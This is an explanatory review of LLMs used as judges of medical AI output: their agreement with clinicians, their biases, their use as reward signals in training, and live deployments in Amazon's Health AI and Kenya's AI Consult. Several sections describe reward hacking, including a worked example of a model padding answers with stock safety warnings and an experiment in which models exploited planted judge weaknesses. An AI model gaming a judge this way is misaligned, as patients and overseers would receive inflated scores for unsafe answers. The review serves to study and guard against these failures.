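For each format, Pakull and colleagues then took a judge that agreed well with the experts and calculated what would change if it replaced them. It gave a different score on 57.2% of items and picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons. In the patient letters, it missed 10.2% of the serious errors.

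The first of these figures overstates the problem, because a shift of one point on a five-point scale counts as a change, and clinicians also differ from one another. Most judges were statistically indistinguishable from the human benchmark on the nursing summaries, but all of them were worse than the clinicians on the report summaries. There, the errors of the selected judge, gpt-oss-120b, were mostly systematic. It scored brevity too generously in nearly every report and often did the same for accuracy, but it scored thoroughness too strictly.

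The figure for comparisons rests on only 35 pairs, and its confidence interval runs from 27% to 58%. It is clearer that the judge favored model-written summaries more than the clinicians did, preferring them in 33.7% of verdicts, compared with the clinicians' 7.4%. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6%. All six models leaned the same way as the judge, and reversing the order of a pair changed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts.

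The judge that found about 90% of the serious errors also raised many false alarms. Other combinations of model and prompt found far fewer of the errors, and the worst, Google's medical model MedGemma with the detailed rules, found 13%. Adding the rules that clinicians had used in their training to the prompt made most judges less accurate at scoring. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model or a more detailed prompt will help.

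Pakull and colleagues also report that judges diverged most from experts on the items where experts were unanimous, which would make the judges resemble Judge Y. This is weak evidence that judges fail on easy cases, because the measure compares whole distributions of scores and, as they acknowledge, is stricter when experts agree. By the simpler measures, judges did somewhat better on unanimous items. The finding is still a reason to report those items separately.

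The best Essen judge missed about the same share of errors as the Mayo judge, roughly one in ten, but raised many more false alarms. The two studies differ in language, models and documents, so comparing them cannot show exactly why the Mayo judge did better. Its task was more clearly defined, though, with a few yes-or-no decisions and the relevant guidance in the prompt.

### When dangerous errors are rare

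More than a quarter of the Mayo chatbot's responses were incorrect. Dangerous errors in clinical notes are probably much rarer. If 50 of 1,000 notes contain a dangerous error, a judge that flags nothing, like Judge A in the allergy example, agrees with the experts on 95% of the notes but misses every error.

Suppose a judge performs as well on these notes as the Mayo judge did on the chatbot. It catches 45 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags about 51 of the 950 safe notes. It agrees with experts 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the judge that does nothing. More than half of its alarms are false, and if clinicians begin to ignore the alarms, its benefit will be smaller than its sensitivity suggests.

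Measuring how well a judge catches rare errors also takes many notes. At a rate of 5%, a random test set of 40 notes, about the size that Croxford and colleagues used for their summary judge, would contain only about two with a dangerous error. Even if the judge caught both, its true sensitivity could be as low as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 dangerous errors out of 59, which means reviewing about 1,180 notes. At ten minutes each, that would take one physician nearly 200 hours. Researchers can save time by deliberately adding errors to notes, but artificial errors may be easier for a judge to detect than real ones.

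### What agreement can hide

A shared error is a mistake that the judge and the judged system both make. If both learned from outdated advice about a drug, the system recommends the wrong dose and the judge approves it, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. A second model is therefore a much weaker check than an independent second opinion, and having several judges vote helps less the more often they make the same mistakes.

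Human reviewers can expose shared errors if they know the right answer. In 13 of the 49 studies in the Pittsburgh review, no human expert validated the judge, and in another 21, only one to four experts did. GPT models were the only judges in 27 of the 49.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor text written by its own model. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones even when human raters preferred the latter. The Essen results suggest that using a judge from a different company is not enough to prevent this bias. One of the six judges had written the LLM-written discharge summaries, yet other judges switched towards those summaries more often than it did. Pakull and colleagues think the judges favor a style common to LLM writing.

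LLM judges remain weak at detecting omissions. In a study that Genovese and colleagues review, five older open models rated 1,080 answers to patients' questions. They averaged 97.6% accuracy in judging whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but 68.2% in judging whether it left something out and 70.0% in judging how much harm it could do. Evaluating an answer that misses a penicillin allergy depends heavily on these last two judgments.

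A judge may also lack the facts that make advice safe or unsafe. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" is reasonable for many people but dangerous for someone on warfarin, a blood thinner. Some judges receive the patient's notes, including the one Croxford and colleagues tested. But according to the Pittsburgh review, none of the 49 studies examined whether a judge had this kind of information and used it properly when assessing a clinical recommendation.

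Researchers have rarely checked medical LLM judges for bias. Of the 49 studies in the Pittsburgh review, three tested whether the order of answers mattered, two tested for self-preference, one for a bias towards length and one for demographic bias. None tested whether judges distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones. Text written to manipulate a judge can also change its verdict, and researchers have done little to test medical judges against it.

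Because of these gaps, nobody knows how often judges fail. That is not evidence that they do fail, but it has a similar practical effect for a hospital considering a judge for a live role.

### Newer judges

Much of this evidence concerns old models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most common judge in the Florida review, appearing in 34 of its 134 studies. Results with later models are mixed.

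*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical answers, uses GPT-5.1 as a judge. On 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, GPT-5.1's macro F1 was 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another. These figures are higher than GPT-4.1's as the judge on HealthBench, but the two benchmarks used different questions, criteria and physicians.

On HealthBench's own physician judgments, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer and fairly small open model, against 0.672 for individual physicians compared with their colleagues. A model that a hospital could run itself now agrees with physicians about as well as GPT-4.1 did. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for individual cases, so replacing the judge can change a system's score even if the system stays the same.

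Newer models still do poorly on some tasks. In the Florida review, the lowest percentage agreement of the 13 studies was 66%, for GPT-5.2 matching medical terms to standard concepts. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them. None of these judges uses the strongest generation of models available at the end of 2026. The published figures may well understate what a judge built on one of those models could do, but a hospital would have to test it on its own task to find out.

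### Accurate enough for which role?

An LLM judge can be accurate enough to measure a system's overall performance but too unreliable to check single cases. The Mayo judge gave 85 wrong verdicts on whether a response was correct, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. As a result, it estimated that the chatbot had handled 71.1% of exchanges correctly, very close to the physicians' 72.2%. In a live role the errors would not cancel, because each one would affect a particular patient.

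Hisada and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench cases, one a plain machine translation and the other with criteria that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine. The 18 models tested ranked in much the same order on both versions. But the judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria that differed between them, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same material again. Checking answers against foreign guidance could therefore affect individual patients, even though a developer choosing between models might never notice the difference.

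Errors that are consistently in one direction are a problem even for evaluation. The Essen judge's bias toward model-written text would make a summarising system look much closer to human quality than clinicians think it is, and adding test cases would not correct this. If developers trained a model on those scores, it could learn to write in the style the judge scores highly.

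## Are LLM judges already used to train medical models?

Several research teams have already trained medical models on LLM judges' scores, and at least one company has released such a model for anyone to download. After this training, the models usually score higher when another LLM grades them, but there is no evidence yet that patients fare better.

The Pittsburgh review's claim that no judge has gone beyond a prototype in training is therefore out of date at best. Its explanation, that the lack of a framework held developers back, also has a problem, because developers have used judges in training without one.

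### From score to reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better discharge summaries. The model receives a patient's chart and writes several summaries. A judge checks each summary against a rubric. Each summary's reward is the points earned divided by the points available, as with a HealthBench score.

Most of the research described here then uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each summary with the others for the same chart:

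advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The software adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce summaries with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative advantage. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version. The software then repeats the cycle with another chart.

In a hypothetical example, a model summarizes the case of a patient with a penicillin allergy, and a rubric scores each summary on three criteria. Naming the allergy earns 5 points, listing the discharge medicines earns 3, and warning the next doctor about prescribing risks earns 2. The model writes four summaries, and none names the allergy.

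| Summary contains | Allergy (5) | Medicines (3) | Warning (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and a stock warning | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.39 |
| Medicines only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.28 |
| A stock warning only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The stock warning "Review allergies and interactions before prescribing" applies to every patient and gives the next doctor no information about this one, but it raises the reward from 0.3 to 0.5. After enough rounds like this, the model will add the sentence to everything it writes. The allergy criterion is worth half the points, but the model learns nothing from it here because all four summaries fail it equally.

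The problem is worse if a lenient judge accepts the stock warning as a mention of the allergy, because the first summary then gets 10 points out of 10. A summary that names penicillin and lists the medicines but lacks the stock warning gets only 8. Training on these scores would teach the model to favor the stock warning over naming the drug that could harm the patient.

### The review's three training studies

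It is doubtful that any of the three studies that Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh classed as reinforcement learning clearly fits the training role.

Heilmeyer and colleagues trained their models to imitate physicians' reports from 82,482 visits, and used the judge only to choose among the models after training. The review's table of training studies also lists agreement figures for this work, but the same figures appear in another of its tables under a different study, on ranking medical arguments.

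*Fine-tuning large language models for improved health communication in low-resource languages* (Bui, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compile data for training models to provide health information in Vietnamese. According to the review, a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 89.5% of the time, and no human validated the judge. That figure comes from an evaluation after training, so it doesn't show that the judge was used to train the model. In their list of adaptation methods, Li and colleagues put both this project and the study of cardiac well-being reports under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and not under the methods that learn from preferences or rewards.

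The review doesn't report whether a judge helped select the training examples in either study, so it contains no clear example of the role it describes as stalled.

### What the search missed

The two training papers from 2025 that the Pittsburgh search missed are clear examples of LLM judges being used to train medical models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on an LLM judge's scores, using a separate rubric for each question. One of their two datasets is medical. InfiMed-ORBIT uses software-generated rubrics for each medical case. ClinAlign, from 2026, trains on reusable clinical principles and physician-verified preferences.

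At least one model trained this way is publicly available. The Chinese AI company Baichuan released the medical model Baichuan-M2 in 2025. Its technical report describes reinforcement learning in which the model talks to simulated patients and a verifier scores it against rubrics generated for each case. The release puts the model past the prototype stage as the Pittsburgh review defines it, but does not show that doctors rely on it.

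Li and colleagues partly foresaw the gap when they warned of "hidden judges", components that score, filter or rank clinical content without anyone recognising them as judges. Their examples include the reward signals that shape a model's behavior. They found no study that had audited a hidden judge.

### Health-SCORE

HealthBench's physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, which is expensive to repeat for new training data. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper substitute. They work at Optum AI, part of a large American health-services company.

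They took the physicians' criteria for the HealthBench conversations about health data tasks, such as writing structured notes. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and the team condensed the groups into 29 reusable criteria. Two domain experts checked 500 of the group assignments, about a tenth of the total, with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.9.

During training, an LLM selects the criteria relevant to the conversation, about a dozen on average. The model being trained writes eight answers, and a judge checks each against those criteria. A desirable feature counts +1, a fault counts −1, and the reward is the average. All criteria have the same weight, so a point for concise writing can cancel the point lost for harmful advice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in severity.

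The team trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. On health data conversations held back for testing, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with Health-SCORE, 0.321 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and 0.278 with a single criterion about following the user's instructions. Qwen3-32B scored 0.416 with Health-SCORE.

Selecting relevant criteria made a large difference. When the team applied all 29 criteria every time, the smaller model's score fell to 0.051. One criterion, that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", is right for some conditions and wrong for many others. The selector matched the criteria in the physicians' rubrics 83% of the time, so some answers were still scored on the wrong criteria.

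One example shows an improvement that a doctor would probably recognise. A user asked for a structured note about a child with an ear infection. Before training, Qwen3-32B added ear examination findings that the user had not reported, including a possible bulging eardrum. After training, it used only the facts in the request. Its score on the physicians' rubric rose from −0.25 to 0.82.

Physicians wrote the criteria for the final test, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them. Yang and colleagues justify this by citing GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on HealthBench. That agreement is useful evidence for ordinary answers but weaker evidence for answers from a model trained with an LLM judge, because training favors answers that judges overrate as well as good ones. A judge that rarely makes a certain mistake on ordinary text may make it often once a model has learned to trigger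 it.

The team also repeated one evaluation with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and found almost the same gains as with GPT-4.1, which makes it less likely that the gains came from a quirk of one judge. But that check used answers from GPT-5 with Health-SCORE criteria in its prompt, not answers from the newly trained models, and both judges came from OpenAI.

### Same rubrics, different judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on the medical questions and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* and changed only the judge. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall mark, without adding up separate criteria.

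On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257. Training with each of five judges raised its score to between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the best and worst judge was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. The standard version of the same model, which Alibaba had already tuned for general use, scored 0.307 without any of this medical training, higher than the model trained with the worst judge.

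Training with some of the judges also led the model to write very long answers. The table shows results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with answers cut off after 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Judge used in training | Score | Average characters per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 1,610 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 |
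| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 |

After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the model's answers reached 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before. The model did worse on this test than it had before training. The cut-off also matters in practice, because patients and busy doctors will read only so much text.

The length penalty cut the answers of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini to less than half their length, and the model's score rose slightly. Much of the extra text had apparently been padding. In Health-SCORE, the trained model's final answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. One of the 29 Health-SCORE criteria is that answers avoid redundant or excessive detail, which may explain the drop in length.

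GPT-4o-mini graded all these HealthBench tests, so the scores are again one LLM's opinion of models that other LLMs, or GPT-4o-mini itself, had trained.

### Planting a weakness in the judge

Reward hacking is easy to spot when it makes answers longer, but other forms are harder to distinguish from real improvement because the judge's score rises in both cases. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a judge with a known weakness in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

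They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench data and, separately, on a general dataset for following instructions. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric. A second copy looked only for a planted trick and added a bonus when it found it:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer contained the trick and 0 otherwise. In separate runs, the trick was certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. Because the team recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, it could see when the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. It dated the start of hacking to the point where the gap between the total and the rubric score had widened and the trick had become common among high-scoring answers.

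On the HealthBench data, the model learned to exploit three of the four weaknesses, all except the one for format. The earliest hacking began at training step 68 and the latest at step 460.

Training with a planted weakness led to lower HealthBench scores than training without one. The model started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 without a planted weakness, 44.4 with the bonus for certain words, and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1, below its starting score, even though its training reward had kept rising.

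Wang and colleagues found that the model learned a trick sooner when the trick already tended to appear in good answers. In the HealthBench run where hacking began earliest, the trick was about equally common in good and bad answers, while in the run where it began latest, the trick was clearly rarer in good ones. Six runs across two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, since training for quality also makes other features of good answers more common.

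If the rule holds, a medical model may well learn early to hack its reward with stock safety warnings. Good medical answers often tell the patient when to see a doctor, and one of Health-SCORE's 29 criteria is that the response "suggests consulting healthcare provider". A model can meet that criterion with the same sentence every time. Yang and colleagues list excessive disclaimers and templated phrasing as possible shortcuts, and concede that shorter answers do not rule them out.

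The experiment shows that a small medical model can learn to exploit a weak judge, but it does not measure how often this happens with ordinary judges. The bonus was large, and the team chose weaknesses it could detect. The "clean" score also came from an LLM, so any weakness the Qwen judge already had would have gone unnoticed.

### Weights and rubrics can mislead too

An LLM judge can unintentionally distort a rubric by being more confident about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. They define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score it receives when an answer meets it minus the average score it receives when an answer doesn't. The criterion's actual influence is its assigned weight multiplied by this gain.

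For example, a judge's scores for "advises seeing a doctor" may average 0.95 when the criterion is met and 0.05 when it isn't, a gain of 0.9. Its scores for "the dose suits the patient's kidney function" may be much less clear-cut, averaging 0.6 and 0.3, a gain of 0.3. If both criteria have the same weight, the advice to see a doctor will still count three times as much as the dose. Clinically important criteria are often hard to check, so this imbalance could be common in medicine.

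Fan and colleagues tried to correct the scores by rescaling them so that every criterion had the same gain, but the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the random errors in low-gain scores. They had more success limiting how far any single criterion can separate two answers. They tested the resulting reward in training on writing tasks, so its value for medical models is still unknown.

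The rubric itself may leave out what matters. If an LLM writes a rubric for a discharge summary and omits allergies, a judge using it won't reward the model for including them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by humans and models on 1,147 pairs of answers. Judges picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics, and giving models more computing time to write rubrics did little to close the gap. The team deliberately chose hard cases from chat, coding, science and other general subjects, so the gap in medicine could be smaller or larger. The gap is still a good reason for physicians to check rubrics before training, which is far less work than checking every answer.

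### What two judges can fix

Liu and colleagues also tried training with two judges at once, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. Simply averaging the two judges' scores gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, below the 0.338 achieved with DeepSeek as the only judge. Two changes made the combination more useful.

The first weights each judge's expected mark by the judge's confidence. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible mark from 1 to 5 before it gives one. The team used these probabilities to calculate each judge's expected mark and its confidence, defined as 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain that a summary deserves a 4, so its confidence is 1, while the other is evenly split between 1 and 5. The second judge has an expected mark of 3, a variance of 4, and a confidence of 0.2. The combined mark is (1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2, or 3.8, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

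The second change removes answers on which the judges strongly disagree. Typically, if the marks differ by more than 30% of the scale, the software replaces the answer's reward with the group average, so the answer's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this excluded about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

With both changes, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The gain is modest, and GPT-4o-mini both helped with the training and graded the test.

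Neither change helps when both judges are confident and wrong. If both accept "review allergies before prescribing" as a mention of the penicillin allergy, their agreement gives the answer full weight in training. This makes shared errors more dangerous in training than in evaluation. Li and colleagues describe a loop in which the model repeats a mistake, the judge rewards it, and the next round of training makes it more common. They worry especially about rare diseases and patient groups that seldom appear in training data.

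Developers can also search for hacking directly. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the step at which answers begin to exploit the judge. Yang and colleagues recommend testing with independent rubrics, reading samples for repetitive text, and updating the criteria from time to time. For medical models, probably the simplest and most informative check is to have clinicians read a sample of answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and count the serious errors in each set.

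### Better scores and better care

The evidence that judge-based training raises scores is fairly strong. It comes from separate teams, several model sizes and more than one judge. Yang and colleagues also found an advantage on a translated Chinese benchmark with different tasks and criteria, so the effect isn't limited to HealthBench.

There is much less evidence that clinicians would prefer the resulting answers. Physicians contributed many of the rubrics, but LLMs graded the final answers in the Health-SCORE and *Judging the Judges* experiments. The ear-infection note suggests that some of the gain is real, but the padded answers suggest that not all of it is, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

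There is no evidence on whether training medical models with LLM judges helps patients. Li and colleagues note that none of their three training studies demonstrated an improvement in clinical outcomes. The newer experiments used written test conversations, so they could not have shown one either. A direct test would be to give some clinics an assistant trained with a judge and others the same assistant without that training, then compare missed allergies, wrong prescriptions or return visits.

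### Training without permission

All the training and testing for Health-SCORE took about 30 GPU-hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A university laboratory could afford that and would not need anyone's permission. The lack of agreed safety criteria therefore did little to keep LLM judges out of training, where they are already used.

Li and colleagues could defend the narrower claim that no medical model trained on a judge's scores has entered routine care with evidence that the training was safe. This may well be true, but the obstacle would then be getting a hospital to approve the finished model rather than training it.

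Developers also had criteria of a kind in HealthBench, which gave them a shared definition of a good answer and a score to improve, and several teams soon trained towards it. They had no rule for when a judge is reliable enough to train on, such as a limit on how many dangerous omissions it may miss. This made it easier to go ahead, because there was no standard a judge could fail. Safety criteria would mainly restrict the use of judges in training.

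A hospital that keeps LLM judges out of its own wards may still be affected by them. If a supplier trained the hospital's summarising software on a judge's scores, those scores influenced what the software includes and leaves out, and the hospital may never learn which judge was used.

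## Are LLM judges already used in live patient care?

LLM judges are already used in live patient care, but there is little public evidence on how well they work. Amazon says that automated auditors review patients' conversations with its health assistant and can pass cases to clinicians. In Kenya, an LLM checks clinicians' decisions during visits. A randomised trial found that its warnings were mostly sound but found no clear effect on patients' recovery. The most ambitious project is an AI supervisor that could let another AI system change heart patients' prescriptions without a clinician's approval. It has government funding but is still in development.

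The Pittsburgh review was therefore right that published studies show almost no use of LLM judges in live patient care, but companies use them there more than the studies show.

### Four levels of live use

Suppose a hospital has an LLM write its discharge summaries and a judge compare each one with the patient's chart. The judge's verdict could have four levels of effect:

1. *Checking a sample afterwards.* The judge scores last month's summaries for a quality report. The patients are real, but this is still an evaluation role.
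2. *Flagging cases for a clinician.* The judge warns the doctor that the penicillin allergy is missing, and the doctor decides what to do.
3. *Blocking or releasing.* Software holds the summary back until somebody fixes it, or passes it on to the doctor to sign.
4. *Acting with no clinician.* Software sends every summary that the judge approves straight to the patient's next clinic.

The live role begins at the second level. The table shows the highest level for which there is evidence or a firm plan.

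| System | What the model checks | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic's judge for a surgical chatbot | The chatbot's answers | 1 | Tested on real conversations |
| Scout, Duke's record-search tool | Whether the record supports an answer | 1 | Scout is in use |
| Amazon's Health AI | An assistant's conversations with patients | 2 | Running |
| Penda Health's AI Consult | Clinicians' notes and decisions | 2 | Running |
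| VeriFact | Drafts of hospital summaries | 3 | Suggested use |
| ADVOCATE's supervisor | A heart agent's advice and actions | 4 | Funded, in development |

### Hidden judges

Products for live care can also contain the hidden judges that Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh warn about. Examples include a safety filter that blocks some answers, a retrieval ranker that selects which documents a model receives, and a routing agent that selects which model handles a question. In their view, any component that "scores, filters, or ranks clinical content" is a judge and needs to be validated as one.

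The concern about risk is reasonable. Suppose a summarising model can read only ten notes from a long chart, and the ranker puts the note about the patient's penicillin allergy eleventh. The summary will leave the allergy out. If the judge checks the summary against the same ten notes, it will miss the omission.

But Li and colleagues' definition is too wide. It would include an ordinary keyword search and a pharmacy program's fixed rules, neither of which is an LLM. They even count multiple-choice benchmarks, where an answer key determines the score. A router assesses the patient's question, not another system's answer, and a ranker often sorts notes that people wrote. Of Li and colleagues' examples from live systems, only the safety filter is clearly a judge in the usual sense, and only if it is an LLM that reads another model's answer.

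The wide definition also contradicts the review's main claim that LLM judges remain in evaluation roles, because it implies that they left those roles some time ago. Under this definition, any medical chatbot with a safety filter would have a judge at the third level, blocking and releasing answers. GNQA, the genetics service that the review lists as its one deployed system, would have a hidden judge choosing the paragraphs used to write every answer.

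It seems better to use the word "judge" narrowly and test other components for the mistakes they can make. For example, tests could measure how often a ranker puts a patient's allergy note in the top ten, or how often a safety filter blocks a correct instruction to call an ambulance.

### Checking records and notes

Papers from hospitals mostly describe the lower levels. At Duke, clinicians use Scout to ask questions about a patient's record, and each claim in the answer links to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes the LLM judge as an automated evaluation method for checking whether the source material supports an output, which fits the first level. A clinical committee at Duke oversees algorithms used in care.

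*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that hospitals can't rely only on later audits and users' complaints to monitor quality. It describes a continuous system for monitoring a deployed agent, which combines tests against rubrics, clinicians' live feedback and technical monitoring. It also points out a gap in research on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. One trial of 8,527 encounters measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

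Accuracy is a problem for scribes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medicines. Some notes on telephone calls recorded a physical examination, which could not have taken place. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have prevented them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those inventions, the rate was 24.8%.

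A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), examines a safeguard in which a second model reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Such judges did little better than chance at spotting omissions. Changing the prompt's wording, the criteria or the answer format, or combining several votes from the judge, changed how many notes it flagged but did not make it usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones.

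Searching for omissions partly worked when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, such as "patient is allergic to penicillin", and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This is roughly the reverse of VeriFact, which starts from the statements in the summary. But no method came close to solving the problem, and this one still misses any fact that the model leaves off its list.

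The audit's figures also depend on LLM judges. Two models from different families tried to refute 5,898 possible errors, and Fox and colleagues counted only the 618 that survived. This strict procedure makes false alarms less likely, but the companion paper says it probably undercounts omissions, so the true share of faulty notes could be higher than 31.3%.

Doctors are supposed to catch these errors when they sign the note. A judge at the second level would help them only if it caught errors they miss, and both could easily miss an allergy left out of the note.

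### Amazon's patient assistant

Amazon launched Health AI in January 2026 for members of One Medical, its primary-care business, and later began offering it to other US customers. The assistant explains test results, answers health questions and helps with prescription renewals, which it sends to a human provider. Amazon describes "auditor agents" that review conversations in real time, "sentinel agents" that monitor the whole system, and ways to pass cases to clinicians.

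In Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care*, One Medical's chief medical officer, Andrew Diamond, says the company automatically evaluates every interaction with Health AI and passes only a fraction to the clinicians who supervise safety. Amazon's chief technology officer for health services calls some of the components "judges". Amazon does not say whether these are LLMs, but they probably are, since Health AI runs on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using such models.

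This looks like a judge in a live role, in a product that anyone in the country may soon be able to use. It is at the second level because its verdict can bring in a clinician. Diamond's description doesn't specify how many escalations happen while the patient is still in the conversation and how many are for later quality review. Amazon doesn't say whether the auditors can stop an answer before the patient reads it.

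Failing to flag an error is also riskier here than in a hospital, where a doctor may notice a mistake in a discharge summary before signing it, even if the judge missed it. If Amazon's auditors fail to flag bad advice, the patient may be the only other person who ever sees it. Diamond says that many people's needs can be met without a physician, so this could apply to a large share of conversations.

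Before launch, Amazon required the assistant to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions in tests on a wide range of synthetic conversations. That is a safety criterion, but Amazon set it and judged the result itself. Its public accounts give no figures for how often the auditors miss errors or raise false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system works well.

### AI Consult in Kenya

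The best evidence on an LLM's verdicts in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its LLM tool, AI Consult, checks the work of clinical officers, who have three years of medical training plus an internship and see patients on their own. AI Consult isn't strictly an LLM judge, because it judges people rather than another AI system. But its use at Penda shows what happens when an LLM reviews medical decisions in real time and someone has to respond.

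Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it works. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good verdicts. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action:

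- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician may ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Even after a red alert, the clinician can keep the original decision. AI Consult therefore interrupts care but does not block it.

Penda had to work through several problems with the alerts that would not show up in a benchmark of old cases. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. It chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning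 models because late advice is of little use.

Staff from Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned from the alerts.

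The team also had LLMs rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Anyone relying on GPT-4.1 alone would have thought the tool was much more effective than the physicians did.

#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with it and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as determined by an expert panel.

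Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for instance, had 585 patients in the control group and only 90 in the AI Consult group.

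The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure, though it may have a modest benefit. Failures were rarer than the team expected, which made a small effect hard to detect. Penda's clinics also already had regular audits and fairly high standards, so the tool might help more elsewhere.

In an expert review of 2,000 visits, the records from visits with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Running the model cost about four cents per patient.

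The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians must have followed the advice only partly or not at all in at least 521 of those, since they followed it fully in only 195 cases overall.

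This suggests that the weak point was often what happened after the warning. If the model had been given more power, with software enforcing each red alert, the 42 bad alerts would also have taken effect unless someone caught them.

The review of red alerts also cannot show how many dangerous mistakes received a green tick. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited AI Consult with helping her find signs of an infant's heart defect, which she said she would otherwise have missed. Researchers would have to review a random sample of all visits to learn how often the tool helps in this way and how often it fails to give a warning when it should.

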